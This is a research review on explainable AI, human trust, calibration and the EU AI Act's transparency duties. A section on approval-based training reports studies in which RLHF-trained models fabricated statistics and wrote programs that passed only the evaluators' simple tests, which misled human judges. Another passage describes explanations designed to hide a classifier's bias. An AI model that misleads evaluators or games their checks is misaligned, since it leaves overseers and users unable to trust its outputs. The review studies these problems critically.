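People trusted a system more when it contradicted itself but reached the expected verdict (3.10) than when its reasoning had no planted flaws but it reached the unexpected verdict (1.97). They were also much more likely to report an error in unaltered reasoning if they had reason to dislike its conclusion. Some of those reports may be fair, since it is debatable whether reasoning that ends in a mistaken moral judgement can be free of errors. The quality of the reasoning still affected trust, as a contradiction lowered it by 1.35 points when the verdict was the expected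 one.

Flaws planted in a system's reasoning had little effect on trust when people missed them. People who noticed a flaw gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed one gave it 3.12, close to the 3.23 for unaltered reasoning. People who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for flaws, so the difference doesn't prove that noticing a flaw lowered trust.

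Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged texts, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but trust hardly differed (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70). Confident wording seems to have made people less critical without raising their trust, whereas in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments it made them think an answer more likely to be right. However, Park and colleagues' averages appear to include the reasoning without planted flaws, so some of the drop may be a fall in false alarms. That would mean the confident tone changed how readily people objected, not just how well they found flaws.

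People may also spot a poor explanation more easily when they can compare it with a better one. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine that they were reporters choosing headlines with the help of AI assistants. GPT-3.5 wrote the headlines and gave various kinds of explanation for them. For one kind, the researchers told it to invent a fake explanation that differed from its actual logic. When participants rated the responses one at a time, their trust did not detectably depend on the kind of explanation. When they ranked responses side by side, they put the fake explanations below the ordinary ones, but above a response that gave no reasons and merely claimed that it had come "after thinking deeply".

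The contrast may be partly due to the rating scale. Most people agreed that they trusted every assistant, which left little room for differences. The rankings also do not show that people can recognise unfaithfulness, since nobody knows whether the ordinary explanations were faithful. A model told to make something up may write an odd or irrelevant explanation, and participants did complain about irrelevant information. Chatbot users normally see one response at a time, so the individual ratings are probably closer to everyday use than the rankings.

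### Why training on approval could favour persuasion

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the response they prefer from each pair. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict those preferences, and adjust the chatbot so that its responses score highly on that model. Palod and colleagues suspect that this training is why one-sided explanations persuade people, and Steyvers and colleagues made a similar conjecture about confident explanations.

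The incentive is easiest to see if people simply approve or reject each answer. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *H* the share of right answers that people approve and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

approval = *pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Training can raise approval by making more answers right, which increases *p*, or by making answers more convincing, which increases *H* (the approval rate for right answers) and *F* (the approval rate for wrong ones). The amount that greater accuracy raises approval depends on *H* − *F*, which measures how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones. With Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanations, *H* was 74% and *F* was 58%. At those rates, getting ten more answers in every hundred right would raise approval by only 1.6 percentage points, while raising both *H* and *F* by ten points would raise it by ten. If people could judge answers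 perfectly, only accuracy would raise approval. Persuasion therefore has the greatest advantage over accuracy on hard questions, where people are worst at judging answers and most need help.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbot responses and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

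The researchers then paid 35 evaluators and ten students to judge answers from before and after training, with more pay for correct judgements. The evaluators had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. The last two columns cover only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
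|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. When the reward was based on judgements of arguments, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Their effort didn't decline, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

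The trained models defended wrong answers more skilfully. Before training, the question-answering model invented evidence that was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators thought of, so evaluators were less likely to find the errors.

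Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their errors misled people far less often. The damage therefore seems to come from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment probably overstates the danger to a patient reader. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Few people could read that much in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were also tiny by current standards and had little ability to gain approval by becoming more accurate.

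### Newer evidence on approval and usefulness

Reward models copy human taste imperfectly, so human taste may not be the only problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied superficial features of responses one at a time and found that reward models' preferences differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. The features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so on average people slightly disliked features that the models rewarded. A chatbot may therefore pad its explanations because a reward model wrongly predicted that readers like padding, and a better reward model could correct that even if readers' tastes stayed the same.

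Better predictions would not be enough if the explanations people like don't help them. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a current model, Qwen 3.6, in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. They asked 1,277 volunteers to judge whether short texts came from a person or an AI. The explanations were hints such as "Look for em dashes", without a verdict. The researchers collected 18,891 preferences between explanations to train one version of the model on approval.

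People who saw only the texts were right about 50.2% of the time. Those who also saw explanations from the untrained model were right 51.2% of the time, and those who saw explanations from the approval-trained version were right at most 55.2% of the time. People did no better than that when the model had been trained to classify the texts correctly itself. A model that answers correctly therefore does not necessarily help people decide, although training on correctness did make a model less misleading in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

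These results partly support the case against training on approval. They suggest that explanations chosen for their appeal are of little use, but not that such training worsens people's judgement. People who saw explanations from the approval-trained model recognised AI-written texts slightly less often than people who saw no explanations, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the untrained model's explanations had a similar effect. The experiment also gave the model less opportunity to persuade people of a wrong answer than Wen and colleagues' did, because the explanations did not argue for a verdict.

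Shu and colleagues obtained much better results by rewarding explanations for the decisions they led to. They first collected 21,263 judgements from people who had read a text and an explanation, and trained a simulator to predict such judgements. They then trained Qwen to write explanations that, according to the simulator, would lead people to the right answer. People who saw these explanations were right 63.8% of the time. In a second task, guessing an American politician's party from a speech, people who saw explanations produced by the same method were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for those who saw only the speech.

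Readers may have improved partly because the new explanations hinted at the answer. When a text was by an AI, 81.4% of the new explanations pointed to features that suggest AI writing, compared with less than 40% for every other version of the model. Readers could therefore do better by following the hints, without learning to judge the text for themselves. When Qwen stood in for the participants in an earlier stage of the study, it was right 76.4% of the time, so people would probably have done even better by adopting its answers.

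## When explanations improve people's judgement

Unlike Shu and colleagues, developers rarely choose explanations based on how they affect people's decisions. More often they take an existing method, such as LIME, and show its output beside the system's advice. Researchers have tested in dozens of experiments whether this makes people's decisions more accurate, and on average it helps very little.

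### The average effect on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people classified cases with or without help from AI. People who received AI advice with explanations were more accurate than people with no support by a standardised mean difference of 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), or about half the standard deviation of individual scores. They were more accurate than people who received advice alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), so most of the benefit came from the advice.

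An effect of 0.09 is hard to notice. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw only the advice about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants after assigning them to a group. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk and 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns. In studies at low risk it was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance.

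The results varied between studies, but a few extreme ones caused most of the variation. When Haag removed five of the 68 comparisons, the average hardly changed and the remaining results varied little more than they would by chance. Explanations therefore seem to have had a similarly small effect in most of these experiments. The effect also did not differ detectably between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for highlighted or weighted features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

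The meta-analysis can't show whether accurate explanations help more than inaccurate ones. Haag suggests that the validity of explanations may matter, but could not test this or several other possible influences because most studies did not report the necessary measures or were too alike. The average of 0.09 therefore covers explanations of mostly unknown quality, and could reflect a few very helpful explanations among many useless or misleading ones.

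Two features of the analysis may also have kept the effect small. Some people in the advice-only groups saw a confidence score, which left less for an explanation to add. Haag also left out experiments in which people saw explanations first and then did new tasks without them, so the average doesn't measure what people learn from explanations.

### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI system's answer, as a path drawn through a maze does. They proposed this theory to account for why explanations rarely lead to complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. They think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. If they are right, we should expect explanations to have a small effect on average.

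*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes one of the clearer successes, which fits the theory. Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues (2023) asked 410 people online to imagine gathering mushrooms for a stew. For each photograph, a fictitious app called Forestly listed likely species, the probability of each and whether it was edible. Half the participants also saw a heatmap and, for each suggested species, the most similar known mushroom according to the classifier. This half made more correct decisions than the other half. Explanations also improved decisions in a repeat of the experiment at an art festival, which produced usable data from 328 visitors.

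People can partly verify the app's answer by comparing their mushroom with the pictures. This check is far from perfect, because Leichtmann and colleagues deliberately chose species with dangerous lookalikes. They also showed the pictures and heatmaps together, so it's unclear from the experiment which of them helped.

Being able to check an answer is no use to someone who doesn't bother. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the cost of checking against its benefit. In symbols, checking is worthwhile when

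*q* × *d* × *b* > *k*

where *q* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking reveals the mistake, *b* is the benefit of correcting it and *k* is the cost of checking. Suppose a program is wrong one time in ten, a check catches half of its mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs an hour. A check then saves three minutes on average, so someone who skips a five-minute explanation is behaving sensibly. If the program improves until it is wrong only one time in fifty, a check saves just 36 seconds. Explanations can help by making checks quicker or more likely to reveal a mistake. When a mistake could mean a missed melanoma, even a slow check is worthwhile.

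People do seem to save effort in this way. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out. Each person made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction in an explanation, telling readers to pick the wrong option to show they were paying attention, and 87% of those tested missed it.

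Spillner and colleagues first thought that these participants had not taken the task seriously, but the participants' accuracy suggested otherwise. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. In general, after allowing for other factors, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

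People who read explanations only when the AI disagrees with them save time, but they are unlikely to catch a mistake that they and the AI have both made.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs, called cognitive forcing, including one that made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. People who have already formed a view can compare it with the advice and are more likely to notice a conflict. According to Spillner and colleagues, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less.

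The results of the dropout task are less encouraging. The AI's advice helped people raise their accuracy from 65.5% on their first choices to 72.3% on their final ones. But the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so people would have done about as well by accepting all its suggestions. The figures also combine people who saw explanations with people who did not, so the improvement can't be credited to the explanations.

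Committing to an answer can make people slower to abandon it, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them miss good advice. Spillner and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which answering first improved joint performance. Answering first should help most when people defer too readily to a system that is often wrong. In the data Berger and colleagues analysed, however, people were too reluctant to take advice that was usually right.

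An explanation can also be partial, leaving some of the thinking to the reader. de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) had people find the shortest path through a network in one experiment and correct spelling and grammar in another. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, although performance varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people enjoy effortful thinking. In both tasks, people could check a suggestion by adding up the length of a path or rereading a sentence. Partial explanations might help less with predictions that nobody can check.

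### Explanations that teach

An explanation's benefit may appear only later, when people face a similar problem without help. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. Online workers practised two tactics, the fork and the pin, and a program recommended a move when they made a mistake. One group got no explanation. Another got placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third got explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn," which the researchers call actionable because they give people something to use in later decisions.

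Everyone then solved new puzzles alone. The score for each puzzle was

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so it rewarded both speed and accuracy. The averages were 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.110 with none. Each puzzle needed two correct moves, so these scores correspond to solving it without mistakes in about 30, 48 and 41 seconds.

The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant, but that between actionable explanations and none was not. Even the first result is somewhat uncertain. Shymanski and colleagues kept 208 of 371 attempts, discarding those that were unfinished, very slow or very error-prone. They removed almost the same share from each group, so this probably didn't create the difference. But the remaining attempts came from only 70 people, and the analysis appears to treat attempts by the same person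 as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, found a similar pattern with a less familiar task. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages at which to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. After ten practice cases, participants did ten more without help and earned a bonus for accuracy. Those who had seen actionable explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen placebic ones, but not detectably smaller than those who had seen none. The group that saw actionable explanations also earned larger bonuses than both other groups.

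People rated actionable and placebic explanations as equally satisfying in both experiments. In the chess experiment, they were no more satisfied with either kind than with no explanation, although the researchers had expected any coherent explanation to satisfy them.

The chess explanations did not have to reflect the program's calculations to help players. The researchers wrote them by hand to describe the position on the board. A player can see that the pawn attacks both pieces and look for the same pattern next time. The pension explanations were designed to reflect the calculator that supplied the right answers, so they were accurate about both the subject and the system. Neither experiment tested whether people had learned when to reject the program's advice.

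### Information about a system's limits

Accurate information can improve people's judgement by lowering their confidence in a system, as it did when highlighted snow exposed the husky classifier's flaw. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling users where a system fails is enough to improve their judgement. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that they published their plan before collecting the data. They showed 418 British adults 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap.

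One group saw no examples of the system's output before starting. Three others saw confident predictions, unconfident ones or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. The researchers also divided the cases into five sets, with the AI's accuracy varying between sets, so they could compare the effect of what people were told beforehand with the effect of the cases they saw.

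The demonstration did not make people more cautious. The group that saw it rated their trust in the predictions at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 in the group that saw no examples. But the first group had seen examples as well as the warning, so a fairer comparison is with the group that saw the same kinds of examples without the warning. The difference between those two groups was small enough to be due to chance. People may have trusted the system more because they had been shown more about it.

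Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had been told in the introduction. Their main evidence comes from the gap between each person's ratings and the AI's measured performance on that person's cases. For trust ratings, the set of cases explained on average about 31% of the variation in this gap, and the introduction about another 3%.

Part of that difference comes from how the gap between trust and accuracy is calculated. Suppose everyone rated their trust at 70 regardless of what they saw. That rating would be 10 points too high for people given cases the AI got 60% right, and 5 points too low for people given cases it got 75% right. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in the gap, even though nobody had noticed how good the AI was. In the raw trust ratings, which avoid this problem, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the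 variation and the introduction added 5.4%.

Participants also never learned which predictions were right. The sets therefore gave them little evidence of how well the AI performed, and may have influenced them through the lesions and scores shown. The lack of feedback also explains why their ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. The experiment is better evidence that a short warning has little effect than that experience teaches people how far to trust a system.

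General lessons about AI may be no more effective. In Leichtmann and colleagues' study, some participants learned how the mushroom classifier worked before using it, but this had no significant effect on their decisions. They had to apply the lesson to each photograph themselves, whereas explanations of individual classifications gave them something to compare with the mushroom.

### Whether expertise helps people catch errors

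Experts should be better than laypeople at spotting a bad explanation, but they may have less to learn from a good one, and clinical experiments give this second point some support. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experienced ones gained nothing significant. But in the follow-up to Chanda and colleagues' study, explanations made dermatologists slightly more accurate than AI advice alone did.

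The form of the explanation may also matter. Kraft and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the image than with ones based on typical examples. The feature-based explanations also made them more receptive to the AI's advice, which could account for some of the improvement if the advice was usually right.

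Kraft and colleagues tested whether experts could catch an AI's errors in their everyday work. Eight professionals, each with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics, searched overnight recordings for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. An AI system suggested where the arousals were. In some sessions it also showed its confidence and the signals that had most influenced it, such as breathing or heart rate. The suggestions appeared either from the start or after the experts had scored the recording themselves.

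The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked arousals that are real) and recall (the share of real arousals that someone marks):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Experts often disagree about which events are real, so the researchers used two standards. One was a consensus built mostly from the participants' own unaided scoring. The other was the set of annotations used to train the AI, in which a single expert had scored each recording. These are the results for the recordings that participants first scored alone:

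| Standard | Experts alone | Experts with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| AI's training annotations | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The AI did not help the experts by the consensus standard. After seeing its suggestions, each expert marked on average about 13 more correct arousals and 34 more false ones. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the experts could not reliably tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones. This standard is somewhat unfair to the AI, though, because a real arousal that nearly all the experts had missed would count as false. The experts improved considerably by the other standard, but this may only mean they moved closer to the habits of the people whose annotations trained the AI.

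Kraft and colleagues also report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when experts reviewed their own scoring. This figure compares the experts' F1 score with the AI's own score on the same recording, and the AI's scores varied. The unadjusted scores, measured against the AI's training annotations, are less impressive:

| When suggestions appeared | Experts with explanations (AI alone) | Experts without explanations (AI alone) |
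|---|---|---|
| After the experts' own scoring | 0.59 (0.66) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| From the start | 0.54 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.74) |

Scores were higher with explanations in one setting and lower in the other. Each of the four conditions used a different recording, so the recordings may account for some of these differences. Eight participants are too few to determine how much the explanations helped.

Explanations raised the experts' trust in the AI from 7.3 to 8.8 on a ten-point scale, slightly above their confidence in their own scoring (8.4). All eight said that explanations helped them check suggestions. Expertise helped one of them notice that the AI had marked arousals while the patient was awake, which the scoring rules do not allow. But they had many suggestions to review and no feedback on which were right.

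One scorer stood out for trusting the AI too much, saying it had marked 95% of arousals correctly. On the recordings that the experts had also scored alone, only 35% of the AI's suggestions matched the consensus, and 62% matched its own training annotations. The scorer added many of these suggestions and went from 156 to 236 false arousals by the consensus standard. In a later session without explanations, the scorer looked only at the moments the AI had flagged, accepted nearly all of them and finished in five minutes, compared with a median of 18. The AI happened to perform well on that recording, and the scorer's total was the most accurate in the group.

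## Whether explanations should aim to raise trust

Researchers disagree about what explanations are for. Some want them to win trust, some want them to show whether a system deserves it, and some think they are most useful when they give people a reason to refuse. The sleep scorer who accepted nearly every suggestion and finished in five minutes would please a hospital that wanted its staff to trust the AI, but alarm one that wanted them to check it.

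### The case for aiming at trust

People who distrust a reliable system lose its benefits, which researchers call disuse. Suppose doctors follow a program in a share *a* of cases, chosen without any sense of when it is right. If the program is right with probability *p* and the doctors alone with probability *q*, then

accuracy = *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*

With *p* at 85% and *q* at 75%, raising *a* from 50% to 80% lifts accuracy from 80% to 83%. More trust helps here even though nobody has become better at spotting the program's mistakes. But if the program is right only 65% of the time at another hospital, the same rise in trust lowers accuracy from 70% to 67%.

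There is good evidence of disuse. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with a bonus for accurate forecasts. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

Later work found the opposite preference. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people for estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than other people. Experts in national security gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The two sets of results are compatible, since Logg and colleagues' participants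 had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may start out favouring algorithms and then lose too much confidence in them after seeing errors.

Neither paper shows that explanations overcome algorithm aversion. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people used an imperfect model much more readily if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, which gave them some control but did not explain the model.

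Kästner and colleagues separate two motives for wanting trust. A company may want more customers, whether or not its product deserves them, while society may want people to trust technology that is reliable. Only the second motive gives anyone a reason to care whether explanations are accurate. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics, found that many papers assumed explainability would build trust but few discussed whether the explanations were accurate or reliable.

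### Trustworthiness first

Kästner and colleagues argue that designers should aim for trustworthiness and treat trust as secondary. They call a system trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detector might therefore be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. Accurate explanations can help make the detector trustworthy to the oncologist by giving grounds to believe that it works properly, whether or not the oncologist ends up trusting it.

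They give three reasons for this order of priorities. Designers have much more control over how a system works than over people's attitudes, which also depend on advertising, past experience and what friends think. An untrustworthy system does harm if people trust it, and one used in court may do harm even if they don't. And trust in a bad system tends to collapse when the system fails, whereas a good one can gain trust through use.

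The last reason is the weakest. Even a good system makes mistakes, and the forecasting experiments suggest that people who see them may abandon the system even when it is still better than the alternative. In other settings people never find out about the mistakes, so experience can't correct trust that is too high or too low. The moral argument also works best where people have to use the system. Where they are free to ignore it, even a trustworthy system, such as one for navigation, does no good if nobody switches it on.

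Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for product designers, makes a similar assumption about commercial products. It advises designers to help users calibrate their trust, and suggests that warning users about a possible error may reduce their trust in one prediction but increase their use of the product over time, because they will be disappointed less often. This is plausible for products whose errors users eventually discover.

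### Explanations as reasons not to trust

Peters and Visser (2023) argue in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that raising trust can correct disuse but not its opposite, overtrust. Lowering trust doesn't correct overtrust either, because people then rely less on right and wrong outputs alike. People need to be able to find reasons not to rely on a particular output. An explanation that reveals such a reason has succeeded, even if it doesn't raise scores on a trust questionnaire.

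They think the phrase "appropriate trust" obscures the difference between lacking trust in an output and actively distrusting it. When trust would be inappropriate, a person might do either, but only distrust involves suspicion and watchfulness. They therefore want users to have both trust and "healthy distrust".

As evidence that trust and distrust are separate, Peters and Visser cite an analysis by Randall Spain and colleagues of the popular twelve-item trust questionnaire, which has five items about distrust. The answers fitted two related factors better than a single factor. This suggests that the two are separate, but questionnaires often split this way just because some items are worded negatively. Peters and Visser also cite experiments that did not involve AI explanations. In some, distrust improved memory and creativity, and in one, people in a trusting frame of mind accepted more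 misinformation.

*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) discusses the work of the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it also leads people to disbelieve correct information. General suspicion is a response bias, just as general trust is. Peters and Visser's goal, that people should withhold reliance if and only if relying would be wrong, requires sensitivity. Distrust helps people meet this goal only when it prompts them to check and the check is informative.

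The overview *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) gives the position some support. It reports stronger evidence from user studies that explanations help people reject misbehaving models than that they help people trust models that deserve it. The husky experiment fits this pattern, but Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment does not, since its explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers nearly as much as of right ones. Explanations seem to help people reject a bad output mainly when the fault is visible in the explanation.

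Paaßen and colleagues extend the argument to systems that work as intended. In their example, a health insurer uses a certified program to predict customers' future illnesses and sets premiums accordingly. A customer may reasonably distrust the arrangement because the insurer would profit from overestimating the risk, even if it never does so. The distrust concerns how the insurer uses the program, so accurately explaining the program's calculations would not address the main cause.

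Paaßen and colleagues consider the objection that such distrust will delay useful systems, and ask how long an institution should have to wait for everyone to get over it. They reply that past discrimination, data theft and surveillance justify taking time to deliberate. That is a fair defence of caution about a new proposal, but it is less convincing for a diagnostic program with a long public record of accuracy, and they don't say what evidence should end the wait. They acknowledge that distrust is a limited remedy, since many people lack the knowledge to direct it well, and an employee or a welfare applicant may have to accept a system's output anyway.

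### Trusting the doctor who uses the system

For Ferrario and Loi, trusting a system means relying on it with little or no monitoring. An explanation therefore fosters justified trust only if it gives people good reason to monitor the system less.

They doubt that explanations can do this for a doctor's trust in a program. The program's reliability depends on how often it is right, which developers can measure without explaining anything. An explainable program tested on a few cases doesn't deserve more trust than an opaque program that has succeeded on many varied cases. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but after that only the improved program's performance matters. A doctor who studies the explanation of each diagnosis is monitoring the program, and so, on this definition, trusting it less.

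However, they think explanations can support a patient's trust in the doctor and the program together. Suppose a dermatologist disagrees with a program that is more accurate on average than dermatologists of similar experience. The explanation highlights pixels far from the lesion, so the dermatologist overrules the program. If explanations help doctors recognize when to overrule it, the pair becomes more reliable than the program alone, and patients have a reason to check the pair's diagnoses less. The public can then trust AI because it can trust the people who use AI "not to trust it (fully)".

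This resolves the paradox, but patients benefit only if doctors overrule the program on the right occasions, and the evidence that they do is modest so far. In Haag's meta-analysis, adding explanations to AI advice improved accuracy very little, and the sleep experts could not reliably tell good suggestions from bad ones. The dermatologist's inference also requires a faithful heatmap. If the program had examined the lesion and the heatmap wrongly showed otherwise, the dermatologist would have rejected a good diagnosis.

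The definition of trust is also debatable, since a surgeon may count the instruments after every operation without distrusting the nurse who laid them out. But the underlying point holds even under a looser definition. The IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, observes that people need trust only where they face uncertainty, so transparency may reduce the need for trust rather than increase trust.

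### Whether pursuing plausibility is wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that designing explanations to be convincing raises an ethical problem. People explain things for different purposes, such as teaching, assigning blame or persuading. Someone who asks why an AI system made a decision wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. If the designer rewards explanations for being persuasive, the designer and the user have different goals. The conflict is worst when the system is wrong, because a persuasive explanation then makes an innocent mistake look more like a deliberate lie.

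They illustrate this with a film review that calls a documentary about the history of Iran interesting and says the writer was only disappointed that it was so short. A classifier wrongly labels the review negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label. But the classifier's developers trained it to highlight the words that people would give as reasons, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. A reader sees a clumsy but forgivable error and doesn't learn that the classifier is biased against films about Iran.

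A heatmap or a highlight has no intentions, so "lying" better describes what the developers do when they choose what to reward. The argument is strong with that correction, and it is more pressing because chatbots are trained on human approval.

The objection that implausible explanations are useless supports making explanations intelligible, which is different from making them convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg's Trojan explanations, in which the position of the highlighted words secretly encodes the verdict, are faithful, but a reader learns nothing from them. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* also warns that people may reject a sound system because they can't follow its explanation. But an explanation can be easy to follow and still lower trust. The students who saw the highlighted snow understood it at once and concluded that the classifier was bad. Jacovi and Goldberg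 want the reader to understand the steps before judging whether they are plausible.

In their proposed remedy, the classifier decides on the full text, a second component selects words, and the system checks that the classifier reaches the same verdict from those words alone. The reader then knows that the highlighted words support the verdict, but not whether they include everything that mattered. If "disappointed" alone is enough for a negative verdict, highlighting it would pass this check without showing the role of "Iran". Designers can therefore mislead people even with faithful explanations, by choosing the most agreeable of several.

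### Selecting what people see

Someone has to choose what each explanation leaves out. Liu, Su and Lease (2025) point out in *Rhetorical XAI* that explanations also work as arguments, which shape how useful and credible a system seems. Atf and Lewis describe a distinction that Natasha Dwyer, who studies digital trust, draws between trust enforcement and trust empowerment. Designers enforce trust when they select data that will lead people to trust, and they empower people when they give them what they need to decide for themselves, including against the system.

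An app for checking moles would enforce trust by listing only the signs that support its diagnosis. It would empower users by also listing the signs against it and the skin types on which it often fails, and by making it easy to see a doctor instead. The misleading bail explanations that left out race and gender are an extreme case of enforcement. A milder case is the impulse to nudge people into finding an explanation plausible and accepting it, which Visser and colleagues call common.

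Dwyer, Basu and Marsh (2013), in *Reflections on Measuring the Trust Empowerment Potential of a Digital Environment*, argue that researchers should not measure success by a rise in trust, because distrust can be as valid a choice. They also reject testing whether people made the "right" choice, because trust is personal. This second objection seems too strong for trust in a diagnosis, which is right or wrong whoever receives it. It is more reasonable for deciding whether to give a company one's photographs, since two well-informed people can weigh the same risk differently.

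### What European law requires

According to *Beyond Digital Pessimism*, from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the European Commission has consistently presented trust as a foundation for the adoption of new technology, from the data protection regulation of 2016 to the AI Act of 2024. On this view, laws against harm will make people more willing to use digital services, much as Kästner and colleagues hope that trust will follow trustworthiness. However, the specific duties in the AI Act mostly concern information and oversight.

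Article 13 covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and programs for assessing job applicants or borrowers. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. Article 13 does not set a test for whether an explanation of a single output is faithful.

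Article 14 requires human oversight of the same systems. The people overseeing them must be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard or reverse it, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This comes close to requiring Peters and Visser's healthy distrust. Awareness may have little effect, though, since showing people an AI's weaknesses did not make them more cautious in Ventura and colleagues' experiment.

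Article 86 gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered include those used for credit scoring and pricing health insurance, so the customer in Paaßen and colleagues' example could invoke this right. Medical devices as such are not covered, so a patient whose doctor used a melanoma program generally could not. The wording requires explanations to be intelligible and implies that they must be accurate, since a false explanation would hardly be meaningful, but it doesn't specify how to check them. The older data protection regulation separately entitles people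 to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

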